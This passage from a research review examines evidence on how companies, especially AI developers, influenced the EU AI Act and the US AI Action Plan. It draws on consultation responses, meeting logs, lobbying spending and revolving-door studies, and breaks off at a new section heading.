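The 2020 consultation asked for views on a White Paper that set out the Commission's early thinking on AI. In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) analysed 505 responses from companies, campaign groups, research institutes and other organisations based in the EU. They expected the main conflict to be between promoting innovation and protecting people, with companies leaning more towards innovation because they exist to make a profit.

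Every type of organisation expressed concern about AI and supported some mandatory requirements, so the sides were closer than the later public argument might suggest. Businesses were less worried about the downsides and preferred laxer rules, and the gap between them and other organisations was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

Tallberg and colleagues measured preferences, not influence, but their results affect how to interpret claims of influence over the Act. Business did not oppose regulation as such in 2020, so the passage of a binding law was not in itself a defeat for industry. Any industry success would have to be in the details, such as which systems count as high-risk and who checks them.

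The consultation also took place more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about the later dispute over general-purpose models, in which the developers of the most advanced systems had the most at stake.

### Two theses on what survived into the law

Two master's theses have tried to connect the 2020 responses to the legal text. They are weaker evidence than a published study would be, but there is little other evidence on this question.

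In *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics*, a one-year master's thesis at Lund University, Loehr (2022) used computer-assisted text analysis to estimate which groups influenced the AI Act through the consultation. The thesis predates the final law, so its findings can concern only the Commission's proposal. Like Klüver, Loehr treats the information a group supplies as the main source of its success. She finds that the smaller coalition of civil society groups did better than expected.

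Loehr argues that using an algorithm avoids the bias of interviewing lobbyists and officials. It does, but researchers still cannot use it to distinguish influence from prior agreement. A coalition that did better than expected may also have done worse than business.

*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, extends its analysis to the final Act and offers an explanation that does not depend on lobbying. Lake proposes that legal drafting filters requests, because a law has to say who must do what and who will check it. A request for conformity assessments can therefore become an article, while an appeal to human dignity or European competitiveness mostly cannot, whoever makes it.

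Lake analysed 326 of the 440 position papers submitted to the consultation, excluding those that were too short or not in English. Keyword rules assigned sentences to themes such as fundamental rights, innovation or certification, and a clustering program sorted the papers into six groups based on how much of each paper dealt with each theme. The groups only partly matched types of organisation. Companies and business associations made up about 70 percent of the industry-oriented group, but companies were also prominent in the largest group, which concentrated on standards, certification and the design of oversight.

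Lake applied the same rules to the 2020 White Paper and the final 2024 Act, then measured how similar each group's profile was to each document. Every group's profile was less similar to the Act than to the White Paper. The drop was smallest for the group concerned with technical governance, larger for the rights-oriented group, and largest for the innovation and industry groups. Lake concludes that institutional filtering explains this pattern better than lobbying capture does.

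The filtering explanation is plausible, and anyone who uses consultation data to allege capture should consider it, but the test is much too crude to show that it is right. Officials may drop a campaign group's broad appeal to democratic values because they can't find a way to write it into an article, even if no company has lobbied against it. The coding rules match words and ignore what the commenter wants. In one of Lake's own examples, a footnote that names the Catalan Competition Authority is coded as a belief about markets because it contains the word "competition". A company that opposed all new regulation and a campaign group that demanded it could both score highly on the theme of governance and regulation.

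The same flaw may have produced the main result. The words that trigger the governance theme include "regulation", and the AI Act, like any EU regulation, uses the phrase "this Regulation" throughout. Unless Lake's cleaning step removed those sentences, the Act would score far higher on governance than a White Paper does, and the papers that discuss regulation most would seem to have kept their place. The thesis is also inconsistent about how much text the rules capture. The main text gives about 9 percent of sentences, while an appendix implies about half of those in a typical paper.

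The finding that industry lost the most similarity is also weak evidence that policymakers rejected its arguments, because the keyword rules, like text-reuse software, cannot detect when a company persuaded them to delete text. Lake acknowledges that the thesis cannot establish causes and suggests interviewing Commission officials and parliamentary staff as a next step.

Filtering and influence can also occur together. If requests written as workable legal duties are most likely to survive, organisations that employ regulatory lawyers have an advantage. Lake notes that organisations differ greatly in their ability to write this way.

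### What developers asked for in the US AI Action Plan

The best comment record of the leading AI developers' views comes from the US. In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what should go into a national AI Action Plan. NITRD, the federal office that helped run the request, published 10,068 responses after removing duplicates and irrelevant submissions.

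IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by a think tank that had also submitted recommendations, counted 9,313 responses from individuals. About 95 percent of these concerned AI and copyright, and many came from people worried about artists' livelihoods. IFP also found 721 organisational submissions likely to contain substantive proposals.

About 605 of the recommendations IFP extracted dealt with evidence of AI risks. They included standard tests for dangerous capabilities, mandatory testing by developers or outside auditors, and systems for reporting incidents. Compared with other organisations, developers of the most advanced models concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and America's position abroad, and avoided risk evidence.

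Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, classified all the responses with a language model and closely read 45, including those of 16 large technology companies. Carvão is a former IBM executive who advises start-ups. The classification is of limited use here because its "civil society" category mixes individuals and charities with trade associations and companies such as PepsiCo. The more informative close reading found that advocacy for safety was largely absent from industry's submissions, with Anthropic the notable exception.

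Anthropic asked the government to require tests of powerful models for abilities that threaten national security, and to keep the AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST that tested advanced models. OpenAI warned against a patchwork of state rules and, like Google and Meta, wanted federal law to override them. Google accepted some transparency through technical reports and "model cards" that describe a model, provided companies did not have to reveal trade secrets. Microsoft supported a risk-based approach built on NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and asked the government to fund NIST properly. IBM preferred voluntary impact assessments to mandatory outside audits.

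Companies disagreed about safety rules, but most of the large developers wanted them to be voluntary, national or both. A researcher who counted the plan as a win or loss for "industry" would have to decide whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's position represents the industry.

### Whether the plan moved towards the developers

The White House published the 28-page plan in July 2025. The plan has no legal force, which limits what any company could have gained from it. *AI in every home*, an analysis by the IAPP, compared the plan with submissions from 755 organisations. The IAPP is an association of privacy professionals and had submitted a comment itself. Its account of the plan matches the developers' requests only in part.

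| Request | Who made it | What the plan contained |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law to override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta | No override, but agencies should weigh a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds |
| Required tests for national-security risks | Anthropic | No requirement, but support for evaluating AI systems |
| A well-resourced NIST | Microsoft | Many new tasks for NIST, at a time of staff and budget cuts |
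| Support for open models | Meta, IBM | Support for open-source and open-weight research |
| Stronger export controls | Anthropic | Export controls as a top priority |

On safety, the plan was closest to the position of companies that wanted no new mandates. IAPP reports that many organisations, including some that shared the administration's enthusiasm for streamlining development, asked for guardrails on high-risk uses of AI. The plan contained none beyond new and continuing work at NIST. Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* notes that the plan recognised the value of a wider system for evaluating AI, with testbeds and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under supervision. Developers could support such a system without taking on new duties.

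The evidence does not show that the comments produced this result, because the administration had announced its direction before anyone commented. According to NITRD, the January 2025 order that commissioned the plan aimed to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation", so a company that asked for light regulation was asking for something the president had already ordered. The government also published no draft of the plan, so there is no starting point from which to measure movement towards OpenAI's position or away from Anthropic's.

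The plan's treatment of state laws shows how hard it is to tell whose ideas it adopted. IAPP lists the pressure on states among the ideas that came mainly from the administration, while Carvão and colleagues quote OpenAI, Google, Meta and several venture capital firms asking for federal law to take precedence. Both accounts can be right, since the White House had also backed an attempt in Congress to freeze state AI laws, which failed shortly before the plan appeared, and the companies could have made their case to officials in person as well as in writing.

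Changes to NIST's risk framework are easier to attribute. Many commenters endorsed the existing framework, and some wanted NIST to become an independent regulator. The plan instead ordered a revision that would remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. IAPP found that only a few organisations had made "woke AI" a priority. The reasons for the planned changes to a document that much of industry already liked therefore came mostly from the administration, which a simple count of industry wins would not show.

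The plan did not mention copyright, the subject that nearly all the individuals raised. This is consistent with the finding that mass comments rarely change final rules. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of AI consultations in three countries, similarly argues that policymakers are not really listening to citizens. The omission left the matter to the courts, and at the plan's launch President Trump said that copyright enforcement should not go so far as to hold back innovation. This favored companies already training models on copyrighted work, which could continue unless a court stopped them, over the artists who wanted the government to act.

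A better test would need a draft, a final text and comments with names attached. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, comes close. Its working group published a draft in March 2025, received over 60 submissions and explained in the final version how it had used them. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the submissions, a far more even mix than in most of the dockets described above. But the group had promised respondents privacy, so it summarised the feedback without saying who had sent it. Readers can compare the two versions, but they cannot tell from the summary which changes developers requested.

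## Meeting records: who officials meet and whether their requests succeed

Many of the companies that comment publicly also talk to officials in private. The European Commission has published logs of its leaders' meetings with outside organisations since 2014, and researchers can link these logs to the comments to test whether requests succeed more often when the organisation making them has met the people in charge. The largest study of this kind finds that they do, but the advantage is smaller than it first appears and its cause is hard to identify.

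### A published draft as the starting point

*Does Access Mean Success?* (Logeart, 2024) covers 482 regulations from 2015 to 2023 that the Commission could adopt without a vote in the European Parliament or the Council. Most were technical rules on subjects such as food, farming and transport. Of the 443 regulations listed by department, only three came from the department responsible for digital policy. But the AI Act gives the Commission similar powers, such as changing the amount of computing power above which a general-purpose model faces extra duties.

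Before the Commission adopts such a regulation, it publishes a draft that its departments have already agreed on, and anyone can comment for four weeks. It can publish only one draft per regulation, so officials cannot test several versions. Logeart treats this draft as the text the Commission would have adopted if nobody had commented. A request therefore doesn't count as successful if the draft already contained what the company wanted.

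Logeart measured success in two ways. For the first, she kept only the binding parts of the draft and final texts, including the annexes, which often hold the thresholds and exemptions. Software removed common words, reduced the rest to their stems, split the texts into five-word sequences and listed the sequences that had changed between the draft and the final text. A comment counted as successful if it contained at least one of them. In one case, an association of farm machinery makers put the wording it wanted for a rule on lighting products in bold, and the final rule changed in exactly that direction.

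A comment needs only one shared sequence to count as a success, so a longer comment has more opportunities to succeed. Doubling a comment's length multiplies its odds of success by about 2.3. The list of changes includes deletions, so the measure can record a success when a company quotes a clause and asks the Commission to remove it. Software that looks only for added wording would miss these cases. But if the Commission deletes the clause, a comment that quoted it in order to defend it would also count as a success.

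For the second measure, Logeart used the language model GPT-4 to list the changes in each article that affected policy, list the requests in each comment, and judge whether any request had been met. Length matters much less on this measure, since doubling it multiplies the odds of a met request by only about 1.2.

Of the 129,153 comments, 119,593 came from citizens, whom the meeting logs do not cover, so the analysis uses 8,319 comments from organisations. The copying software classified 29 percent of these as successful, and GPT-4 13 percent. Logeart read a random sample of the comments GPT-4 had classified as successful and found that many commenters, especially companies, had won an exemption for their own sector. Others had delayed the date a rule took effect, by up to ten years. Such changes could matter a great deal in a safety rule, even if the rest of the text stayed the same.

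As in other comment studies, a match does not prove that the comment caused the change. National officials vote in committee on many of these texts, and their objections could lead to an amendment that a company also wanted. On average, the software matched only about 11 percent of the altered wording to any comment.

### What a meeting was worth

Logeart counted an organisation as having access if it had met a Commissioner, a member of a Commissioner's private office (cabinet) or the head of a department at least once before the regulation was adopted. The meeting could have been years earlier and on another subject. By this definition, 46 percent of comments from business associations came from associations with access, compared with 37 percent for non-governmental organisations and 27 percent for individual companies. BusinessEurope, Google, Airbus and the consumer organisation BEUC each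 had more than 250 meetings.

The December 2024 draft gives two meeting totals, 36,101 in its introduction and 39,098 in its data section, and does not explain the difference. The total rises to 45,047 when each organisation at a joint meeting counts separately. The discrepancy probably has little effect on the main result, which depends on whether an organisation had any meetings.

Organisations with access wrote longer comments, wrote more often in English, French or German, and were more often based in the EU. Any of these could help a comment succeed, so Logeart used a statistical model to estimate how likely each comment was to come from an organisation with access, given its length, average word length and language, the organisation's type and origin, and the regulation concerned. Logeart then paired comments from organisations with access to comments from organisations without it that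 had nearly the same estimated likelihood, which left 3,802 comments. Logeart also compared each comment with the five most similar ones on the same regulation, which kept the whole sample but left some differences between the two groups.

In Logeart's regressions, comments from organisations with access had about 25 percent higher odds of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures. The four main estimates range from 22 to 29 percent. Logeart describes these comments as 25 percent more likely to succeed, but the probability rises by less than that. On GPT-4's measure, 13 comments in 100 succeed, so the odds are 13 to 87, or about 0.15. Raising the odds by a quarter gives about 0.19, or a success rate of just under 16 percent.

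| Measure of success | Average success rate | Rise in odds with access | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying software | 29% | 25–29% | 5 percentage points |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 22–29% | 3 percentage points |

Access is therefore associated with three to five more successes per 100 comments. This conversion is approximate because the average rates include comments from organisations with access. The lowest of the four estimates is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

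The average combines very different results for occasional and regular visitors. Organisations with one to three meetings did no better than those with none. Those with nine or more had odds of success about 50 percent higher, enough to raise a 13 percent success rate to 18 or 19 percent. Meetings with the Commission's president, its vice-presidents or the heads of departments were associated with larger gains than meetings with cabinet members. A start-up that gets one meeting with a Commissioner's adviser will probably gain little from it.

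### Connections or information

Access might help because officials learn something useful in meetings, or because they favour people they know. *How Lobbying Matters* (2025), a review of recent research, finds evidence both that lobbyists persuade officials with information and that they trade money for access and influence.

Logeart tried to separate the effect of a company's connection to an official from the effects of its reputation, its expertise and its knowledge of how the Commission works. The test used the change of Commission in December 2019, when some Commissioners and senior officials left and others stayed. Suppose a company met an official in 2018 and commented on a draft in 2021. If the official had left, the company had lost the connection but kept its other advantages. If the official had stayed, it still had them all. A difference between the two cases would therefore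 suggest that the connection mattered.

The test also covers meetings around the time of the draft, when a company could pass on relevant facts, and meetings after adoption, which could not have affected the text. An apparent benefit from meetings after adoption would suggest that organisations with access are simply better at lobbying. One regression includes all the types of meeting and covers only comments made under the new Commission.

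| When the organisation had met the Commission | Change in odds of success | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| From three months before the draft until adoption | −19% | No |
| Earlier, under the same Commission | +11% | No |
| Under the previous Commission, with people who stayed | +60% | Yes |
| Under the previous Commission, with people who left | −12% | No |
| After adoption | +9% | No |

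Only past meetings with people who stayed made a clear difference, and Logeart concludes that political connections matter more than information, inside knowledge or quality. The evidence is suggestive, as she says, but not strong. Given its margin of error, the 60 percent figure could be anywhere from about 9 percent to well over 100 percent. The gap between people who stayed and people who left is only about two standard errors, even if the two estimates are treated as independent.

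The result may also partly reflect the seniority of the officials who stayed. Frans Timmermans, Margrethe Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis all stayed and became executive vice-presidents, and meetings at that level went with larger gains throughout the study. Recent meetings with serving officials should also build connections, so it is odd that they did not help. Logeart's answer is that only long-standing connections count.

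Logeart (2025) has since revised the paper and states the conclusion more firmly in the new abstract, calling connections "the key driver of success through access". The abstract also describes an additional test based on changes in each organisation's active connections over time. This is an improvement because it removes the effect of an organisation's fixed characteristics, such as a long-established reputation. It does not rule out that an organisation gained contacts and improved its lobbying in the same period.

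In the 2024 version, Logeart's matching also does not account for an organisation's wealth or size. Wiedemann's *Firm Lobbying in the European Union* uses Commission meeting data to show that larger, more profitable and more valuable companies lobby more. The matching also relies on word count and word length, which are poor substitutes for the quality of an argument. *Does Access Lead to Influence?* raises the possibility that groups get both access and influence because officials think they are powerful. A Commissioner might meet a large employer and accept its request for that reason, without the meeting affecting the decision.

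These problems could make meetings look more effective than they are. Using the draft as a baseline has the opposite effect, because it leaves out whatever companies won before publication. Logeart accepts that earlier meetings may have influenced the drafts.

### Evidence from the United States

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit, and left several agencies to write the details. Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, studied the agencies' published logs of their contacts with outsiders in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013). Banks, their trade associations and their law firms accounted for about 93 percent of the meetings held before the agencies published a proposal. Public interest, labour and research groups accounted for most of the rest. Most of the written comments from the same period were form letters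 from individuals who wanted a strict rule, so the comments alone are a poor guide to whom the agencies met. Krawiec's counts do not measure how far the meetings changed the rule.

Haeder and Yackee came closer to that question in *Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015), a study of more than 1,500 regulations under review at the White House. Rules were more likely to change during the review when interest groups lobbied on them. This pattern held when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had. The result supports the Center for Progressive Reform's finding about such meetings, with the same caveat that contentious rules may attract both lobbyists and changes. A change is also not necessarily the one lobbyists wanted, but Haeder and Yackee used individual cases to show that some rules had moved in the direction lobbyists wanted.

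Share prices can reflect a deleted clause or a rule that never appeared, which text comparison handles badly. Brian Libgober's *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (2020) found that banks that had met with the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, outperformed the market when it released new rules. Hughes's *The Pitfalls of Pay to Play* describes a similar study, in which Jeffrey Brown and Jiekun Huang used White House visitor logs from 2009 to 2015 to link companies' visits to higher share prices and more government contracts. But the Cato Institute's *All the President's Friends* points out that companies more exposed to government policy have more reason to seek access. They may also gain more when rules are relaxed, even if their meetings had no influence.

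Joshua Kalla and David Broockman avoided this problem by running an experiment, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all campaign donors. It told randomly chosen offices that the attendees were donors and told the rest only that they were local constituents. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors.

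Because the wording was assigned at random, the difference must come from the mention of donations. This is the strongest causal evidence in this area, but it concerns how people get a meeting, not what the meeting achieves. It also concerns members of Congress, who need campaign money, and their staff, whereas the agency officials who write most detailed rules do not run for office.

### Who met officials about AI

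Records of meetings on AI are much less informative than Logeart's data because nobody has linked them to individual requests as systematically. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, counted meetings during the final year of negotiations over the AI Act. It used meetings declared by members of the European Parliament (MEPs) up to 12 October 2023, and counted a meeting as being about AI if its title or the related file mentioned the subject. This method would miss a discussion of the AI Act logged as "digital policy" and would include a meeting about AI in farming.

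MEPs declared 277 such meetings in 2023, of which 185 were with companies or trade associations. The imbalance was greater at the top of the Commission, where 84 of 97 meetings on AI were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Google had ten meetings with Commissioners and their cabinets, almost as many as all civil society organisations together.

Business also has most of the meetings on other subjects, so the AI figures need a comparison. Euronews (2025) reported the shares of meetings across all subjects under the Commission that took office in December 2024. The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026) gives the shares for the 13 Commissioners involved in the current drive to simplify EU law.

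| Meetings | With business | With civil society or NGOs |
|---|---|---|
| MEPs on AI, 2019–2022 | 56% | 13% |
| MEPs on AI, 2023 to October | 67% | about 10% |
| Senior Commission officials on AI, 2023 | 87% | 12% |
| Commission on all subjects, to May 2025 | about 67% | 16% |
| 13 Commissioners in the simplification drive, 2025 | 84% | 8% |

The Commission's meetings on AI were more lopsided toward corporate interests than its meetings in general, but about as lopsided as its meetings on other matters where companies had a lot of money at stake. Euronews (2026) reports that corporate interests took part in 90 percent of the meetings on the Clean Industrial Deal, the EU's plan to support heavy industry while cutting emissions. The rows cover different years and different grades of official, so small differences between them mean little.

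Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the meetings helped change the Parliament's position. In March 2023, the Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating general-purpose systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. There were 67 declared meetings that month, the most of any month that year. The Parliament later dropped the idea and proposed lighter duties for foundation models, the large models on which other AI products depend. The timing is consistent with the argument, but the proposal would have attracted lobbyists whether or not they could change it. An MEP from the European People's Party, the Parliament's largest group, also objected publicly that the plan covered many activities that were not risky.

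The report's conclusion that large technology companies had "largely succeeded" in blocking requirements for foundation models was premature, because it appeared in November 2023, before the negotiators had agreed on a final text. The Act that passed in 2024 imposes duties on all providers of general-purpose models and stricter ones on the most capable.

Contact has grown since then. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that technology companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with MEPs in the first half of 2025, with AI regulation and the Code of Practice often on the agenda. MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) reports that AI was the most lobbied topic in that period. The figures come from the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which put the rate at three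 meetings a day, a figure that is correct for working days.

*Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026) reports a Financial Times analysis of meetings since the June 2024 European election. It found 302 for Google and its subsidiaries, 257 for Apple and 239 for Amazon, more than for any European company. The meetings covered every subject, from app stores to data centres. *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) says the same analysis shows that American technology companies have more influence than European ones, but the analysis counted meetings and money and did not measure influence.

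The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules* reports that Meta met far-right MEPs 38 times in the current parliamentary term, up to January 2026, and once in the previous term. The campaigners who counted the meetings link the rise to the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would delay parts of the AI Act. Meta may well be courting these MEPs, since the far right has gained seats and supports deregulation. But the Parliament also tightened its disclosure rules between the two counts, so some of the increase may reflect better records.

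The Commission "firmly rejects" the claim that technology companies shaped the Omnibus, and says that civil society, small firms and academics had an equal chance to contribute. *Transparency kritisiert Einfluss von US-Lobbyisten auf EU-Politiker* (Verstl, 2026) describes a similar dispute in October 2026, in which the anti-corruption group Transparency International accused two EU politicians of giving American companies and organisations privileged access during a reform to cut red tape. The Commission disagreed. Both sides may be right about the facts, because groups can have an equal chance to contribute without having an equal number of meetings.

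Britain's records are harder to use. Government departments regularly publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, including the month or date, the organisation's name and a short statement of purpose. Researchers can count how often ministers met each developer, but a typical purpose, such as a discussion of AI, does not show whether the company spoke about safety tests, copyright or where to build a data centre.

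### What companies spend on lobbying

The technology industry spends about €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, over 50 percent more than four years earlier, according to *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025). *Tech giants top lobbying spending* (Pisonero Hernández) gives a lower figure of €73 million for large technology companies in 2026. The two totals probably differ in coverage, since the lower one comes from LobbyControl's *The EU corporate lobby league 2026* (2026), which includes only organisations with budgets of at least €1 million. Organisations declare these amounts themselves.

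In the United States, companies must report every quarter what they spend on lobbying the federal government. The largest spenders do much more than develop AI. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying (2026)* puts Meta's spending in 2025 at $26.29 million, the most of any company in any industry, followed by Amazon at $17.89 million and Alphabet, Google's parent company, at $13.10 million. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, again the most among the large technology firms but slightly below its quarterly average for 2025.

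Lobbying spending by companies that specialise in AI is growing faster, from a lower level. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the US watchdog group POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million combined in the third quarter of 2026, 22 percent more than in the second quarter and nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

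The totals do not show whether a company spent money supporting or opposing a measure such as a testing requirement, because the reports list the general issues and the government bodies that lobbyists contacted, but not the individual meetings or the company's position. POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight, as Anthropic did in its comments on the AI Action Plan, although an advocate it quotes says that all the money is on the side of "no regulation, no accountability".

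Companies also spend more on lobbying in response to proposed regulation. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, and a company facing that many bills will hire more lobbyists than one facing none. If no law passes next year, heavy spending will look like the reason, even though the same spending would have preceded a strict law that the companies opposed.

### What the logs leave out

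Until December 2024, the Commission's logs covered only Commissioners, their cabinets and the heads of departments. They now cover all management staff (Kergueno 2025, *New data, more corporate access?*), but still leave out the more junior officials who often write the first draft. Logeart's study therefore counts a company that had met only a middle manager as having no access. If such meetings helped, companies with and without recorded access would look more alike, and the study would understate the value of access.

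Records from the Parliament have different gaps. Transparency International EU's *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in* found that MEPs had logged meetings with the organisation under three names. MEPs typed about half of all entries as free text instead of choosing from the official register, which makes totals unreliable and unregistered lobbyists hard to spot. Logeart had the same problem with the comments and had to correct register numbers by hand.

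Meeting logs also contain little about what people discussed. The public can ask the Commission for its minutes, and one set shows that in March 2023 Microsoft wanted rules on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", which would have spared the developers of underlying models. Nobody can make such a request to an MEP. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch MEP, chose to tell Corporate Europe Observatory that OpenAI had demonstrated ChatGPT to her and asked for flexibility, and that Microsoft's staff had argued for voluntary commitments. The names of those present can also be missing. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, suggested that when someone requests the names of company representatives, the Commission ask them whether they consent to being named.

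Meeting logs usually leave out phone calls, messages and conversations at conferences, and they normally don't show who asked for a meeting. A meeting is recorded the same way whether an official called in a company to learn how it tests its models or a lobbyist pressed for the appointment for months. Only the lobbyist's request is clearly an attempt at influence, although the company could use either meeting to make its case. Refused requests also go unrecorded, so researchers cannot compare organisations that got a meeting with those that tried and failed.

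The EU's logs also don't cover contacts with national governments, even though those governments negotiate EU laws. Corporate Europe Observatory learned only through requests to the Swedish government that Google and Microsoft had sent position papers to member states during the closed negotiations on the AI Act. In a paper dated 13 October 2023, Microsoft argued that the Act should cover only the most capable foundation models. On 17 October, news came out that the negotiators were considering a separate tier for such models. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks. The company may instead have guessed correctly or heard about the tier from a journalist, and a meeting log could not show which.

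## Career records: people who move between government and AI companies

Logeart's results suggest that a company's requests are more successful when it has known the officials for years. A company can build such ties through many meetings or hire someone who already has them. Hiring is unusually easy to study because US lobbying reports name each lobbyist, and directories and law firm websites list their past government jobs. Economists have used such records to study how officials behaved before they left government and what their contacts were worth afterwards. For AI, the evidence so far consists mostly of lists of people who changed jobs.

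### Leniency or expertise

An official who hopes for a job in industry can go easy on the companies that might hire her, or she can become so good at the work that they will pay for her skill, which may mean being tough on them. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, call these the "rent seeking" and "human capital" hypotheses. Officials who later leave for industry should be more lenient in office than their colleagues if rent seeking dominates, and tougher if human capital does.

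The clearest evidence of leniency toward future employers comes from patents. Many US patent examiners leave after a few years for better-paid jobs at the law firms that file applications for inventors. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked just over a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for their future employers than for other firms, a relative increase of 12.6 to 17.6 percent.

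That gap could arise without favouritism if examiners admire firms that file good applications, and so both approve more of those applications and apply for jobs there. The study's design makes this unlikely to explain the whole gap. The patent office allocates applications within each technical unit roughly at random, so examiners cannot pick the easy ones. Tabakovic and Wollmann also compared the same examiner's decisions on different firms, which removes the effect of an examiner who is generous to everybody.

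They then looked at law firms that had not hired the examiner but had offices in the same postal district as the firm that did, because someone who takes a job in one neighbourhood has probably considered other jobs nearby. Those firms got more patents too, by about 4 to 7 points. The favour was larger in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers also drew 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, a common sign of lower quality. A tacit understanding would produce the same pattern as an explicit deal.

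Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) seem to behave differently. deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. Most stayed at the agency, but about 31 percent left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally. They did not count wins, because 93 percent of the cases settled.

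Lawyers who later joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures. Damages were 28 percent higher when the lawyer joined a firm at the 75th percentile for such work than when the firm was at the median. But enforcement was weaker on some measures when these lawyers worked in Washington, close to the agency's senior officials, and when they joined firms that already employed many SEC alumni.

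More capable SEC lawyers may both win more cases and get better job offers. deHaan and colleagues reply that, if so, everyone who left for a good firm would look tough, but they found the pattern only among those who joined firms specializing in SEC work. A harder problem is that they could study only the cases the agency brought. Michael Smallberg of the watchdog POGO raised this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, saying his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before cases reached litigation. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

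The two agencies may differ because of what outsiders can see. A large award against a well-defended company advertises the lawyer who won it, whereas nobody hires an examiner because of a patent she refused. An official who writes AI safety rules might soften a testing requirement to please a developer, or write a demanding one that makes her the obvious person to hire when developers have to comply with it. The human capital account also implies a harm that neither study measures. An official who hopes to be hired for her expertise gains when the rules are complicated, and complicated rules, even when they are strict, favour developers that can afford to hire people who understand them.

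Neither study covers rule-making, as deHaan and colleagues note about theirs. An examiner has far more freedom than most people who draft rules, since supervisors mostly approve the examiner's decisions with little scrutiny. Many people work on a rule before it is published, so one lenient official matters less unless she controls the draft or her colleagues share her hopes of an industry job.

### What former officials sell

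Former officials' earnings show whether clients pay for their knowledge or their connections. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) uses US lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008 to study former congressional staff who became lobbyists. When a senator retires, dies or loses an election, the senator's former aides keep their knowledge of policy but lose a connection in office. The paper therefore compares these lobbyists' revenue before and after the departure with that of lobbyists whose former bosses, in the same party and chamber, stayed in office.

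Revenue fell by 24 percent on average, or about $182,000 a year for the typical lobbyist in the study. It had not been falling before the senator left, it dropped within six months of the exit, and it was still about 20 percent down three years later. The loss was 36 percent for lobbyists connected to members of the Senate Finance Committee and close to zero for those whose senators sat on neither that committee nor Appropriations, the other powerful money committee. Losing a House member made no clear difference on average, which fits the idea that clients were paying for connections to powerful politicians.

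*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* gives expertise a larger role. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) covered about 37,000 lobbyists over ten years. They counted lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had donated to the politician's campaign, and as experts if they worked on a narrow range of issues. When a politician moved from, say, a health committee to a defence committee, connected lobbyists tended to start working on defence too, which would be surprising if their main asset were knowledge of health policy.

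But politicians did seem to seek out experts. About 17 percent of the non-specialist lobbyists connected to a given politician belonged to the opposing party, and the share was 9 percentage points higher among specialists. A politician who only wanted favours from friends would have no reason to be connected to more opponents among the specialists. Clients paid 3 to 5 percent more for a contract when the team included a relevant expert, and 8 to 10 percent more when it included someone with a relevant connection. These averages leave out a lot of variation, and a donation is a rough sign of friendship, but the higher premium for connections than for expertise agrees with the Senate study.

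These prices measure what clients think a contact is worth. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues point out that they have no direct evidence that clients got anything for the money. Companies usually stop paying for something useless, but a client may find it hard to tell whether a lobbyist's work changed a bill.

### Former officials among AI lobbyists

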